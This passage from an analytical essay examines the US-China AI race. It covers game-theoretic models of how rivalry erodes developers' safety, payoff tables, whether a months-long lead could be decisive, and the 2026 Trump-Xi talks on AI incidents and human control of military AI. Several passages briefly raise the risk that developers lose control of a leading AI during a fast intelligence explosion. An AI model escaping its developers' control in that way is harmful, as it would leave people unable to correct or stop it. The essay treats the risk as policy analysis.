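In the model, the leader's safety depends on the team in second place, which may be American. Suppose one American company is 0.1 behind the leader and a Chinese one is 0.2 behind, both with an enmity of 0.5. The American company limits the leader's safety to 0.2, and that limit would stay the same if the Chinese company closed.

This is probably close to the real situation at the top of the industry, where Anthropic and OpenAI are nearer to each other than any Chinese developer is to either. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He blamed the two companies and didn't mention China in the post, which Smith (2026) reproduces in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Smith doesn't think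 American companies are the whole problem, since one of his two missing pieces is making China "properly scared" of AI.

If American companies don't much mind losing to each other, say with an enmity of 0.1, the American rival in the example no longer limits the leader. The Chinese company limits it instead, and the leader's safety is 0.4. A law that bound every American developer would have the same effect. China therefore matters more to the argument when Congress is considering such a law than when American companies compete without restraint.

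Some of the harm from haste is the same whether the competitor causing it is Chinese or American. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if developers move twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study the models at each level of ability before better ones replace them. Much safety research also consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, and the results are of little use if competition keeps a company from stopping when a test goes badly, even if its competitor is another American company.

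### How a mistaken belief could start a race

The leader has to guess how much the follower would mind losing, and may guess wrong. The table applies the model to a lead of 0.2, with enmity set at 0.5 for "high" and 0.1 for "low".

| China's real enmity | American guess | American safety level | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1 | United States | 0% |
| Low | High | 0.4 | United States | 60% |
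| High | High | 0.4 | United States | 60% |
| High | Low | 1 | China | about 20% |

If the United States wrongly believes China is racing, it needlessly creates a 60% chance of disaster. If it wrongly believes China is not racing, it loses the race, but the chance of disaster is only about 20%, because China can overtake a leader that takes every precaution by giving up just 0.2 of its own safety. An American who considered a Chinese victory half as bad as a disaster would find the two mistakes equally bad. Someone who considered it worse than that would prefer to rush. In reality, an American developer that saw China pulling ahead would probably drop some of its own precautions, so the last row is too optimistic.

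The table also treats China's enmity as fixed. Chinese leaders who saw the United States cutting precautions to beat them might well come to fear an American victory more. If their enmity rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the mistaken American guess would become correct.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar argument with a different kind of model, in which each country either races or holds back. The table gives the payoffs for the United States as supporters of racing see them, and then as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise them.

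| Who races | Supporters' payoff | Revised payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 |
| Only the United States | 4 | 3 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |
| Only China | 0 | 0 |

The supporters' payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States does better by racing whatever China does, even though both countries would prefer neither racing to both racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race because a race makes catastrophes more likely, and they lower the payoff for racing alone because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

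That conclusion depends on the further claim that a country which races makes its rival more likely to race. In their revised payoffs, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if China races. If China's choice were independent of America's, even a small chance that China would race would therefore make racing the better choice for America.

Suppose China would race with 90% probability if the United States did. On the revised payoffs, the United States does better by holding back if this would cut the probability below 60%. On the supporters' payoffs, the probability would have to fall below about 27%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on their numbers, but the calculation shows that the disagreement is about how much China's decision depends on what the United States does. Someone who thinks China has already decided should favour racing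 on either set of payoffs, but there is good reason to hold back if China is likely to respond to American restraint.

"America is the country that started the AI race," Trump said in July 2025, and he promised to win it, according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025). *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an essay by Edemilson Paraná in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, describes much the same cycle of restrictions and self-reliance as Liu and Widder, and calls it a "technological security dilemma" that can escalate even if neither side wants it to. This account serves Beijing's interests because it makes American export controls look self-defeating, but China's chip programme does fit it.

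The rest of the record suggests that racing rhetoric alone is less likely to start a Chinese race than some critics fear. American officials have openly called for a race to AGI since at least 2024, and China has still not pooled its chips for one. It has responded to American policy mainly by protecting its chipmakers, companies and researchers. Perhaps Beijing doesn't believe the talk, or is slow to act on it. Evidence that an American laboratory was close to superintelligence might have a much larger effect than rhetoric.

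In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave three reasons to think that no race to AGI was under way: governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved freely between countries, and many of the best models were open-weight. China's travel restrictions have since weakened the second reason, but the other two still largely hold for China.

### Whether a lead of months could be decisive

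Supporters of racing often imagine a particular level of AI that would let its owner dominate anyone with a weaker system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of capability. An AI at level 30 might well give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over a country at level 15, but not necessarily over one at level 29. The advantage therefore depends on how far ahead a leader could get, and they give several reasons to expect rivals to stay close.

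Catching up tends to be easier than advancing the frontier, especially for a follower that can learn from the leader's models. AI developers also have poor security. Experts generally put them at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means being able to stop a top-priority operation by a powerful state. A state could therefore steal the leading model or, failing that, sabotage the leader's data centres or even fire missiles at them. Better security would weaken these points, and advanced AI might help developers achieve it.

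The main reply is that an intelligence explosion could make even a short lead decisive. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that speed, ten times the normal rate, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. That would matter in a war, but in Aschenbrenner's example from the Gulf War the winning side was 20 to 30 years ahead. For a six-month lead to equal that, progress would have to be roughly 40 to 60 times faster than normal, and the leader would have to turn its discoveries into working weapons within those six months.

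The calculation treats the lead as fixed, but the lead would grow if AI research sped up much more for the leader than for the follower. A slower explosion might then be enough. A leader that could disable the other country's computers might not need better tanks. A lead of months could therefore be decisive, but only with an unusually fast explosion, weak countermeasures and a leader that stays in control of its own AI.

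A faster intelligence explosion would make a lead more valuable, but it would also make people more likely to lose control of the leading AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. Rushing is therefore most dangerous when a lead of months would matter most.

A country that won the race might not use its advantage as supporters hope. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner expects the United States to reach superintelligence without China starting a war to prevent it, and then make China accept American safety rules or disarm China with acceptable losses. He also assumes that Washington would care enough about safety to do this, and they think the Trump administration has shown little sign of caring. An American monopoly could also help a dictator within the United States.

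According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, RAND has a strategy for people who can't settle the question. It advises the United States to preserve its options, because nobody knows how the next stage of AI development will go. The government would invest in safety research and in technology for checking whether others keep agreements, while still seeking an advantage over rivals. This seems sensible while the size of the prize is unknown, but a government that reacts to every possible prize may look to its rivals as if it is racing.

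### A follower that slows down too

An American slowdown would shrink the American lead less if Chinese developers, who learn from American models, slowed down too. The table shows how long a follower would take to catch up if it started six months of normal American progress behind. Speeds are relative to the normal American pace.

| Follower's speed | Leader stops | Leader runs at half speed |
|---|---|---|
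| Full | 6 months | 12 months |
| Three quarters | 8 months | 24 months |
| Half | 12 months | never |

If half of China's speed comes from copying American advances, a complete American pause could last a year instead of six months before China caught up. If American developers slowed to half speed rather than pausing, China would lose only a quarter of its speed and would catch up in two years. Overtaking would be harder than catching up, because a Chinese developer at the frontier would have no one left to copy and would have to make the advances itself.

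Nobody has a good estimate of how much Chinese developers would slow down if American ones paused. They could keep learning from existing American models for some time after a pause began. Amodei wants to strengthen export controls and protection against distillation, which slow Chinese developers now but leave them less dependent on future American progress. If these measures succeed, the American lead will be longer, but China will be less likely to slow down when the United States does.

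Whether China is racing may not matter much for modest safety measures. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay, argues that worrying about superintelligence affects the race so little that it isn't clear which country it helps. That is plausible for tests before release, which might take weeks, but much less so for a year-long pause. Companies can also take some steps without waiting for China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that Amodei's second essay on pacing lists several that Anthropic has already taken on its own.

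### What Trump and Xi agreed

The third step of the argument Thompson hears is that China won't slow down. This is partly a claim about diplomacy, and the two governments began to test it in 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Trump and Xi first agreed to hold government talks on AI when Trump visited China in May. They met again in Washington from September 23 to 25.

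*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House's account of the September meeting, the two countries would set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November. The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, so the dialogue's name doesn't mean that it is about superintelligence in the usual sense. It was unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments announced the channel and faster work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthrough.

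The Chinese account in Beijing Review focuses more on attitudes. It says the two leaders agreed that their countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other", make good use of the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The quoted phrase sounds like a criticism of export controls, which the White House had no intention of dropping. Paraná attributes the plan for an incident mechanism to American officials, and he writes "AI" throughout. In public, Xi asked for more caution than Trump did. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi urging safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs.

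They met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on American television that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that no major operation should start without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Thibodeau notes that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

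The meetings show that China will discuss the dangers of AI with the United States at the highest level, which counts against the view that cooperation is hopeless. They provide very little evidence about whether either country would slow down. No reported agreement between the two governments limits the size of a training run or the abilities of a model. Keeping a human in charge of an air strike restrains how an army uses AI, but a country could do that while building more powerful systems as fast as it can. The promise is also easy to make, since neither side can check whether the other keeps it and few generals want to give up command to a machine.

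In the same interview, Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the two leaders met, the Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access to rented chips. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
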